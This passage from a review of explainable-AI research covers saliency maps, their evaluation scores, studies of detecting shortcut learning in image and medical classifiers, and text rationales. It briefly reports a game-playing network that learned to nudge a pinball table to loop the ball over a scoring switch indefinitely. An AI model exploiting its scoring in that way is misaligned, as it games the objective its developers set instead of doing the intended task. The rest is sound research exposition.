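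The first group of networks did learn the shortcut. Given a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the pair correctly 92% of the time on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 89% on both sets of pictures.

Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five methods, including integrated gradients, gave to the watermarked area compared with the whole picture. Whether the picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the type of training the network had received explained at most 3%. All five methods marked the watermark for networks that relied on it, networks that had learned it was useless, and networks that had been trained without watermarks. The maps again resembled the output of an edge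 detector.

Unlike the reassuring map of the bird, these maps raise a false alarm about a sound model. Both failures seem to happen because the map highlights whatever is conspicuous in the picture. A well-known earlier study used such a map to argue that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. That may be true, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map could have looked much the same even if the classifier had not relied on the watermark.

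The maps were partly right about the good networks. Watermarks had some effect on those trained without them, which did slightly worse when watermarks appeared. A good network may also need to detect a watermark to ignore it. And Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the pixel values, where random weights had most clearly changed the results of integrated gradients. None of this makes the maps more useful to an engineer who sees a bright watermark and has to decide whether to reject the model.

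### Scoring a map against a human outline

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues entered a system based on their gradient maps in a contest for locating objects in photographs. It was wrong 46.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the winner, a respectable result for a system trained without object locations. Researchers have since used the same kind of score to judge maps as explanations, but the object's position, which was the right answer in the contest, may not be the right answer for an explanation.

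Three scores are commonly used to compare saliency maps with human annotations. The pointing game counts how often the brightest pixel falls inside an outline or box a person has drawn around the object. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside it. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the marked region and the outline by the total area they cover together. Such scores assume that a map should overlap with the human annotation, as *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) notes, but this assumption fails when a model relies on a shortcut.

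He, Chen and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They pasted aeroplanes onto coastal scenes and cats into bedrooms, and trained a network to tell the two apart. It was 96.65% accurate on such pictures and 90.10% accurate on the backgrounds alone, but only 58.45% accurate on the cats and aeroplanes alone, where guessing would get 50%.

Suppose we divide one of the coastal pictures into 100 squares (all numbers here are invented). The plane fills 20 of them and the shoreline 18. The network's "plane" score is 10 points. Each shoreline square contributes 0.5 points and each plane square 0.05. One saliency map marks all 18 shoreline squares and 2 plane squares. A second marks 18 plane squares and 2 shoreline squares. All marked squares are about equally bright, but the brightest are on the shoreline in the first map and on the plane in the second.

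| | Map of the shoreline | Map of the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Relevance mass | 10% | 90% |
| Intersection over union | 2/38 ≈ 0.05 | 18/22 ≈ 0.82 |
| Points lost when we cover the marked squares | 9.1 | 1.9 |

The map of the plane scores best on all three measures, although covering the squares it marks hardly affects the network. The map of the shoreline scores worse because it accurately reflects a faulty model. Researchers who use these scores to choose between methods don't need to ask users for their opinions, because the outline already contains what a person expects to see.

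Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three kinds of tumour in brain scans, with and without an extra training goal that keeps its Grad-CAM maps consistent when a scan is flipped or cropped. With this goal, the brightest pixel fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 36% of scans rather than 27%, and the share of the map's relevance inside the outline rose from 11% to 18%. Doctors would presumably find these maps more sensible. But of three faithfulness scores, which measure how the output changes when the marked regions are added or removed, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and the differences were small, so it can't show that the maps became less faithful, only that better overlap with the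 tumour did not clearly make them more faithful.

For pituitary tumours, the networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the saliency map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in less than 13% of scans. Either the maps were wrong or the networks were using information outside the tumour. The second is plausible because earlier researchers had shown that such information is enough to predict the tumour's type in this dataset. We can't tell which from a low overlap score, and a researcher who worked only on raising the score might remove a useful warning.

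Some papers acknowledge this problem. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) observes that maps pointing outside the box may be the most insightful, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that these scores penalise a faithful map when the classifier uses the surroundings. Both still report the scores, though *SVD-Fusion CAM* also reports tests of faithfulness. *Learn to Rank* (2026) includes such tests too, but presents agreement with object outlines as evidence that its maps are meaningful. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) more accurately describes overlap with medical outlines as a measure of plausibility.

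### Watching the map as the model changes

An alternative is to delete what a map marks and see whether the output changes, as in the last row of the table. He and colleagues found that this test can be badly misleading. In one example, a model had flagged some program code as vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, and integrated gradients did equally well, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Random deletion often lowered scores more on photographs too, probably because deletion produces inputs unlike anything the model has seen. On one set of small photographs, a detector flagged 64% of the altered pictures as unfamiliar, compared with 10% of the originals.

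They proposed keeping the inputs familiar and changing the model gradually. They added a small white square to some training pictures, gave all of those pictures the same label, and saved copies of the network as it learned to rely on the square. A faithful method should mark more of the square as this reliance grows. In one example, the gradient map's correlation with the network's reliance was 0.98, while LIME's was 0.61. Because the picture stays the same, a method that only marks conspicuous things should show no such trend. Another of their tests gradually reveals the square in the picture itself, which is weaker evidence because an edge detector would also have more to mark.

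Integrated gradients, a smoothed variant of it, and a method that covers parts of the picture in turn did best across the image tests. He and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation. Their results favour integrated gradients more than Clark and colleagues' do, perhaps because the white square determined the output for nearly every image that contained it, whereas the watermark was only one clue among many. Some maps may therefore reveal a very strong dependence but fail to distinguish a moderate dependence from none.

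He and colleagues also applied their tests to the network that had learned coasts and bedrooms. The smoothed variant of integrated gradients scored higher than the plain version. In their example picture, the smoothed map marked the blue sky, while the plain map marked both the sky and the plane. Anyone who expects a plane detector to rely on planes would probably find the plain map more reassuring. He and colleagues warn that some researchers choose a method's settings because the maps mark features people can make sense of, regardless of whether the model used those features.

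## Using explanations to find shortcuts and bugs

Explanations have sometimes led researchers to real faults that nobody had noticed. How reliably they do this for engineers depends largely on what the engineers already suspect. A shortcut is known if the person checking a model already has it in mind, and so can pick inputs that contain it and look in the right place. It is unknown if she has only the model, some data and the explanations.

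### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a neural network and an older kind of classifier, both trained on the same 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) Both classifiers recognised horses accurately. The researchers made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels. The network's maps marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse photographs.

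A map alone would be weak evidence, because the maps Clark and colleagues tested marked watermarks whether or not the model relied on them. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's stayed almost the same. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

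The researchers found a different kind of fault in a network that played a pinball video game. Late in training, its maps no longer marked the flippers. They watched those games and saw that the network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real table would have ended the game after a few hard nudges.

Yet they missed a fault in the photograph network, even after examining maps for all 20 categories. The software added strips to the edges of each photograph to make it square. In aeroplane pictures the strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers discovered this only with a program called SpRAy, which computes the maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's maps for horse pictures: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment,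 tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures. A person still had to look at the groups and decide which showed good reasons for answering "horse".

### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in the same way as several published detectors. The X-rays of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, while the others came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers therefore had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at any saliency maps.

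The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that label the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose or fell with the letters, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

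The maps helped here because the fall in accuracy had revealed a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at new hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at other hospitals too, so a shortcut based on either could keep working there.

Without the swaps, the maps would not have settled the question. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that marked heart-monitor wires and written annotations, but describes them only as "possibly representing reliance" on shortcuts.

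### Fifty-four people test dog classifiers

The people who found these faults were researchers who went looking for them and could edit the images to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether other people could use saliency maps in the same way, and for which bugs. They sorted bugs by where they enter:

- Bugs in the training data include shortcuts and wrong labels.
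- Bugs in the model include learned weights that someone has accidentally overwritten with random numbers.
- Bugs at the time of use include inputs of a kind the model was never trained on.

Researchers planted a shortcut by putting every bird in a set of training pictures against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. Maps from most of the explanation methods tested correctly put much of their emphasis on the background. Wrong labels were harder to detect. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the map for a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the same picture with the right label.

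They then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Participants played testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's answers and saliency maps, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound. Another had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles. The rest gave visibly wrong answers because they had been trained on random labels, had random weights in the last layer, or were tested on breeds missing from their training data.

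Participants firmly rejected the models that gave wrong answers, and most said they did so because of the answers rather than the maps. Measuring accuracy would have been enough to find these bugs. Only the background shortcut really tested the maps, because that model's answers showed little sign of the problem.

| Average rating | Sound model | Model using backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
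| Gradient maps | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated gradients maps | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps from many copies of a picture, each with random noise added. With the first two methods, participants rated the faulty model well below the sound one, and most said that its maps did not highlight what they had expected. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. Adebayo and colleagues rightly emphasise that participants were uncertain and that some still recommended the faulty model. But a difference of more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale is also evidence that people can notice a background shortcut when the map marks it. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell how much of the difference the maps caused.

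### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues studied unknown shortcuts, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The earlier example of the engineer with the arthritis model comes from this study. In the hand X-rays, the model had to assign each child to one of five stages of bone development. The researchers added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single category: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a slight background blur that people can hardly see.

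They needed to be sure which models had really learned the shortcut, so they defined a spurious score:

spurious score = P(model answers j after the signal is added | model did not answer j before),

where j is the category that had the signal in training, such as "pre-puberty". Suppose a model puts 200 untagged X-rays into other categories. The researchers add the tag to all of them, and the model now answers "pre-puberty" for 180. Its spurious score is 180/200, or 0.9. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and category.

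With both kinds of model available, they could compare saliency maps in three ways.

| Measure | Map being tested | What they compared it with | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model, picture with the tag | An ideal map that marks only the tag | The method marks the tag when someone knows to include it |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, picture without the tag | Sound model, same picture | The faulty model's map gives no warning |
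| False alarm | Sound model, picture with the tag | Faulty model, same picture | The sound model looks faulty too |

The scores measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays and the tag:

| | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
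|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

All the methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture. Guided backpropagation did best, but it also produced the most similar maps for sound and faulty models. For dog photographs, even a sound model's maps resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.81. Some of that similarity may come from blank areas that both maps share. For the blur, every method scored 0.21 or lower on known-signal detection in the hand X-rays, so the maps failed to show the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

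The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's prediction of a category depends on a concept, which the user defines with example pictures. When the researchers supplied pictures of the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the model's reliance on them, though it did poorly with the blur. When they supplied only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist or the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between its results for sound and faulty models. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps, but it can detect reliance on the tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

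The other method ranks the training pictures by how much they influenced an output. Given a tagged X-ray, it put more tagged training pictures at the top for a faulty model than for a sound one, which would help an engineer who noticed the tags. But researchers often judge this method by how many of the top pictures belong to the same category as the input. That score improved when the model relied on a shortcut, presumably because the tagged pictures all came from one category, so an engineer who trusted the score would have had more confidence in the faulty model.

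### Why pictures without the tag look normal

Suppose the engineer inspects a hundred X-rays and none has a tag. Two simplified models show why she learns so little from them. Let "bone" summarise the medical evidence for "pre-puberty" in an X-ray, and let "tag" be 1 if the X-ray has a tag in the corner and 0 otherwise.

Sound model: score = 2 × bone

Faulty model: score = 2 × bone + 10 × max(0, tag − 0.5)

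The second part of the faulty model is a tag detector that stays at zero until something in the corner looks enough like a tag. If bone is 1, the models behave as follows:

| | Score | Gradient for bone | Gradient for tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, no tag | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Faulty model, no tag | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sound model, tag | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Faulty model, tag | 7 | 2 | 10 |

Without a tag, the two models give the same score and the same gradients. Making a small change to the corner or greying out parts of the picture, as LIME does, doesn't switch the detector on. Any method that examines only how the model responds near this X-ray must therefore give the same explanation for both models. That explanation is faithful even for the faulty model, because it did use the bones this time.

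A real network that can rely on a tag may learn less about bones, which would also affect its maps for untagged X-rays. The low cause-for-concern scores, 0.37 for the gradient and 0.35 for integrated gradients, suggest that this may happen. By the researchers' rule of thumb, those maps were only weakly similar, which doesn't fit well with their conclusion that the maps give no warning. To interpret the scores, we would need to know how similar the maps from two sound networks are. In practice, the engineer has only one model and no sound one to compare it with. Even if she noticed an odd pattern over the finger bones, it would not lead her to the tag, because the tag isn't in the picture.

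The engineer also has to compute the map for the right category. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing the output that the shortcut favours and using an input that contains the shortcut. She can follow this advice only if she already suspects that shortcut.

### Rare shortcuts and chosen examples

An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut might still find it by chance. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out that tests of explanations often remove this element of chance by showing people only inputs that contain the bug.

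Researchers created a natural-looking shortcut by deleting every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as praise, and its accuracy on test sentences with the word fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Highlighting made the fault easy to see, but only in sentences with "movie", and less than 3.3% of the sentences were affected.

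Taking 3.3% as the rate, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has about a 49% chance of seeing even one affected sentence:

1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.49.

One highlighted "movie" in an enthusiastic review would hardly look suspicious. Three or more might suggest a pattern, but the chance of seeing that many is about 3%. The reader would need about 90 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Choosing inputs on which the model fails would improve the odds, but only if the data contains enough negative sentences with "movie" to reveal the problem.

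Researchers still draw conclusions about unknown bugs from tests with known ones. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the explanations "would effectively expose" the problem if nobody had known about it. But the researchers knew which recordings had coughs. The explanation for a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a listener who noticed a marked cough could not be sure the model was faulty.

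### Telling people about the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues directly tested the effect of knowing about the shortcut, with 200 participants who rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

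| Median rating | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model if they had not been told about the shortcut. Among people who had been told, only those shown TCAV scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods were ineffective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

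The medians are slightly more encouraging. Among people who had not been told, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, which might prompt a closer look in a company that takes testers' doubts seriously. The influential training pictures lowered both ratings equally, so they made people more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart.

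Telling people about possible shortcuts did not help much by itself either. Those who were told but saw only predictions still rated the faulty model a 4, since it appeared to work. To recognize the fault, they needed both to suspect a shortcut and to see an explanation that could confirm it.

### Where saliency maps helped

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) found that people could discover a classifier's shortcut from saliency maps without being told about it. The study used a new version of the husky and wolf task, with a classifier that relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without any maps. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so people who based their predictions on the animal itself would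 do badly.

By the third test, people who had studied only the classifier's answers correctly predicted 62.9% of its new ones. People who also saw Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1%. A control group saw maps that were made without the classifier and marked whatever was visually conspicuous. They predicted 61.4%. The Grad-CAM maps therefore helped because of what they showed about the model, not just because they gave people something extra to look at.

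Saliency maps also helped people learn how a classifier told two families of leaves apart. They did not help with a third task, in which a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. People scored 58.8% on the last test without maps and 54.1% with Grad-CAM, and none of the six methods gave a reliable improvement. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image influences the model but not which feature of that part matters. Marking a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model is responding to their length, colour or shape. In the husky and leaf tasks, where maps helped, the least useful methods were among those that scored best on a standard test of faithfulness.

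The husky result may differ from the finding about unknown shortcuts because every photograph has a background, so participants could not miss the shortcut by looking at the wrong pictures, as they could with a tag or the word "movie". Snow and grass are also easy to recognise and name, unlike a slight blur. So people may find an unknown shortcut if it is common, visible and marked on the map. But Colin and colleagues measured only whether people could predict the classifier's output, not whether they would have approved the classifier.

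### Clinicians and a model that judged by age

Hospitals need people to act on such warnings. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the reasoning of medical AI as transparent as possible, so clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this transparency protects patients from a biased model.

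The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician saw descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. The first two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. In the ninth, according to The Hospitalist, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. They randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see saliency maps with the model's predictions.

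The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. The model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its explanation maps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
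|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no maps | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no maps | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. With the standard model, maps added 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when saliency maps were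 added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

Nobody had designed the maps in this trial to look convincing. They highlighted bones where they should have highlighted lungs, and many clinicians still followed the prediction. Users can therefore miss a fault that an explanation displays, even when no one has optimised the explanation for persuasion. A developer who stopped selecting explanations for acceptance would still have this problem. The trial also gives no sign that the maps themselves persuaded clinicians to accept wrong predictions, since accuracy with the biased models was slightly higher with maps than without them.

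Jabbour and colleagues' results don't show why clinicians missed the warning. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Someone who has rarely seen a saliency map may think a highlighted collarbone reflects the map's imprecision rather than the model's actual reason. That reading would be reasonable, because saliency maps often mark irrelevant things for sound models. People can reasonably get used to ignoring a method that raises many false alarms, but they will then ignore its real warnings too.

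The clinicians answered a survey that described patients, and each saw only three biased predictions. With more cases, they might have noticed that the model always marked bones in elderly patients, but they might also have grown used to it.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

A program can examine the explanation for every input in a dataset, so it won't miss a shortcut just because few inputs contain it. SpRAy was an early version of this idea, which researchers are still developing. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* presents tools that repeat the horse analysis and let a person browse the groups of maps.

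Grouping explanations doesn't help if they miss the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues examined a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats each as a possible concept. The method separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of their examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did not have to guess the shortcut because they started from the evidence a good model should use. They trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, in 93,203 chest X-rays, then covered parts of the images. For every condition, networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs covered than with everything else covered. A network trained on X-rays with a box over the lungs still ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 74% of the time. A simple model that used only the patient's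 birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray did so 60% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the X-rays contain shortcuts, and the researchers obtained it without a saliency map. But the test doesn't identify the shortcuts, and it would miss one inside the lungs. Some conditions can also leave genuine signs just outside the lungs, so part of the performance may be legitimate.

Newer methods search for shortcuts inside the network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that techniques for removing shortcuts usually assume that someone has already identified them. Its method splits a vision model's internal activity into concepts, uses gradients to find suspicious ones without labels for the shortcut, and then suppresses them to see what changes. *UNMASK* (2026) also aims to verify, through causal tests, the shortcuts it finds in text classifiers. This approach is sound because the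 researcher changes something and watches how the model responds, as in the test that pasted a tag onto a Ferrari.

Deciding which features are illegitimate is the harder step to automate. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates it by flagging features that a model relies on but that rarely occur with the category in unbiased data. It reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds in a standard image classifier. The rule should catch a source tag in pictures of horses, but it might miss snow in pictures of wolves, because real wolves often stand in snow.

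Many tests of these methods still use planted or known shortcuts, which at least lets researchers check the answers. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five sounds with misleading backgrounds, such as birdsong with wind. Removing the background significantly hurt the classifier's performance for four pairs. It made no significant difference for the fifth, a dog with a clock, so the researchers used that pair to check for false alarms. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies how shortcuts vary across images, but relies on attributes the researchers already know. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that detecting shortcuts "remains a significant challenge for current interpretability methods".

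Adebayo and colleagues argued that only someone with expertise in the subject can make the final judgment on whether a signal is a shortcut. AI agents may now supply some of that expertise. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), agents look at chest X-rays marked to show where one of a model's internal features is most active. They rate each feature from 0 (genuine evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clear shortcut, such as a medical device). But the agents are told that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also had a chest drain, and that the model could be detecting the drain instead. Like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues told about the shortcut, these agents know what to look for, so even perfect ratings would not show that they could find a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

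## Rationales: highlighted words and written reasons

A saliency map can mark a fox's ears without showing whether the model responds to their length or their colour. A rationale can tell people more because it can name the feature in words, but it can also mislead them by naming the wrong one. Text is well suited to testing premise 2, that how an explanation looks can vary independently of the model's reasons, because researchers can delete a word, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

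### Scoring a highlight in two ways

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven collections of texts, including film reviews, encyclopedia passages and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. It scores a model's highlights for plausibility by comparing them with the human ones. One of its measures is the intersection over union of the two sets of words, which researchers also compute over pixels for saliency maps.

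For faithfulness, the benchmark ignores the human highlights and measures how the model's output changes:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here j is the model's answer for the whole text x, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability it assigned to that answer. The highlight is r, and x∖r is the text without it. If the model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. The highlighted words alone should give nearly the original probability, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be low.

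We can apply both formulas, using invented probabilities, to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a film review. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose an ordinary classifier processes the whole review and wrongly labels it negative, mainly because of the word "Iran". A person asked to justify "negative" would mark "disappointed".

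| | Highlight "disappointed" | Highlight "Iran" |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the human highlight | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of "negative", whole review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the highlighted word | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Probability from the highlighted word alone | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is better) | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency (low is better) | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The highlight "disappointed" scores perfectly on plausibility but poorly on both measures of faithfulness. The highlight that would reveal the bias, "Iran", has the opposite scores.

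DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict in real film reviews. They applied gradients, LIME and attention to the same classifier. Gradients and LIME work much as they do for images. Attention uses weights that the classifier computes when it combines information from different words.

| Method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
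| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The agreement score is high when a method ranks the words people marked above the others. LIME scored barely higher than a random ordering, yet of the three methods, it had the highest comprehensiveness, meaning that removing its top words changed the classifier's output the most. Anyone choosing a method by agreement would have picked attention, which had the lowest comprehensiveness.

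Agreement and faithfulness do not always conflict. On e-SNLI, where the model compares two short sentences, LIME ranked first on agreement and on both measures of faithfulness. This is consistent with premise 2, which is only that an explanation can look right without reflecting the model's reasons. It also means that people's agreement with a highlight is not in itself a reason to distrust it.

### What deletion can't settle

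A low faithfulness score doesn't always mean that a highlight is wrong. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, calculated the scores for highlights made by people and found that many were low. In one case, an online comment contained two insults and the human highlight missed one. The highlighted words were a good reason to label the comment a "personal attack", but removing them lowered the model's probability for that label by only 0.001, presumably because the remaining insult was enough.

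The scores also depend on how the model behaves. One classifier predicted "no attack" even when given no text, so an empty highlight scored as almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. Carton and colleagues suggest comparing each score with the score for an empty text, which would reveal this problem. They also warn against comparing scores across models. ERASER's film results avoid cross-model comparison because all the methods explained the same classifier.

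The effects of deleting highlighted words are harder to interpret with large language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that such a model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is removed, and that removing a comma can change its answer. If deleting a highlighted word changes nothing, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may simply be able to predict the answer from the remaining text.

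### Systems that read only their own highlights

One way to avoid deletion tests is to build a system that can't use anything outside the highlight. In Lei and colleagues' beer review system, for example, a predictor sees only the words that a selector picks. DeYoung and colleagues treated such systems as faithful by construction, noting that this assumes the two parts are independent, so they scored the highlights only on how well they matched the words people highlighted.

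Jacovi and Goldberg's Iran example illustrates this gap. The predictor uses only "disappointed", so the highlight is faithful to the predictor but hides the selector's reliance on "Iran". ERASER would score the highlight only for plausibility, and the score would be high.

They also tested whether highlights can carry information that readers would not notice. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's answer from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For a system of Lei and colleagues' design, it predicted the answer correctly for 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% by chance, and for 41% of news articles, compared with 25% by chance. In another test, counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted text predicted the system's answers better than the same counts from the full text.

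Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in such unexpected ways. They acknowledge that their tests don't prove the predictor used these signals. Some of the pattern could also have an ordinary cause, for instance if critics who dislike a film tend to put their verdict in the same part of a review. But the tests show that knowing exactly which words a predictor received isn't enough to know how it used them.

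### Training on human highlights

Developers can make highlights more plausible by training a model to reproduce the ones people made. DeYoung and colleagues trained the select-and-predict system on e-SNLI with and without human highlights. Training with human highlights raised the score for overlap between the system's highlights and people's from 0.379 to 0.692, but raised the score for correct answers only from 0.903 to 0.917.

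In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to judge explanations from two versions of a film review classifier. Both versions classified each review by weighting its sentences, and showed the three sentences with the largest weights as the explanation. One version learned its weights only from whether reviews were positive or negative. The other also learned from 1,800 reviews in which people had marked the sentences that supported the label, and it weighted each sentence by the estimated probability that a person would mark it.

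Online workers then compared the two versions' explanations for 166 reviews that both had classified correctly, and judged which explanation better supported the classification. They preferred the version trained on human highlights for 43% of the reviews and the other version for 20%, and rated the rest as equal. For example, in one negative review, the top sentence chosen by the version without human highlights was about the plot, in which three men start dealing drugs. The other version's top sentence was a complaint that the film's comic set-ups were obvious and the jokes fell flat.

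The weights affect the classification, but they were trained to predict what a person would mark, and the workers judged only how well the sentences supported the answer. Neither the training nor the workers' judgments tested which sentences had determined the answer.

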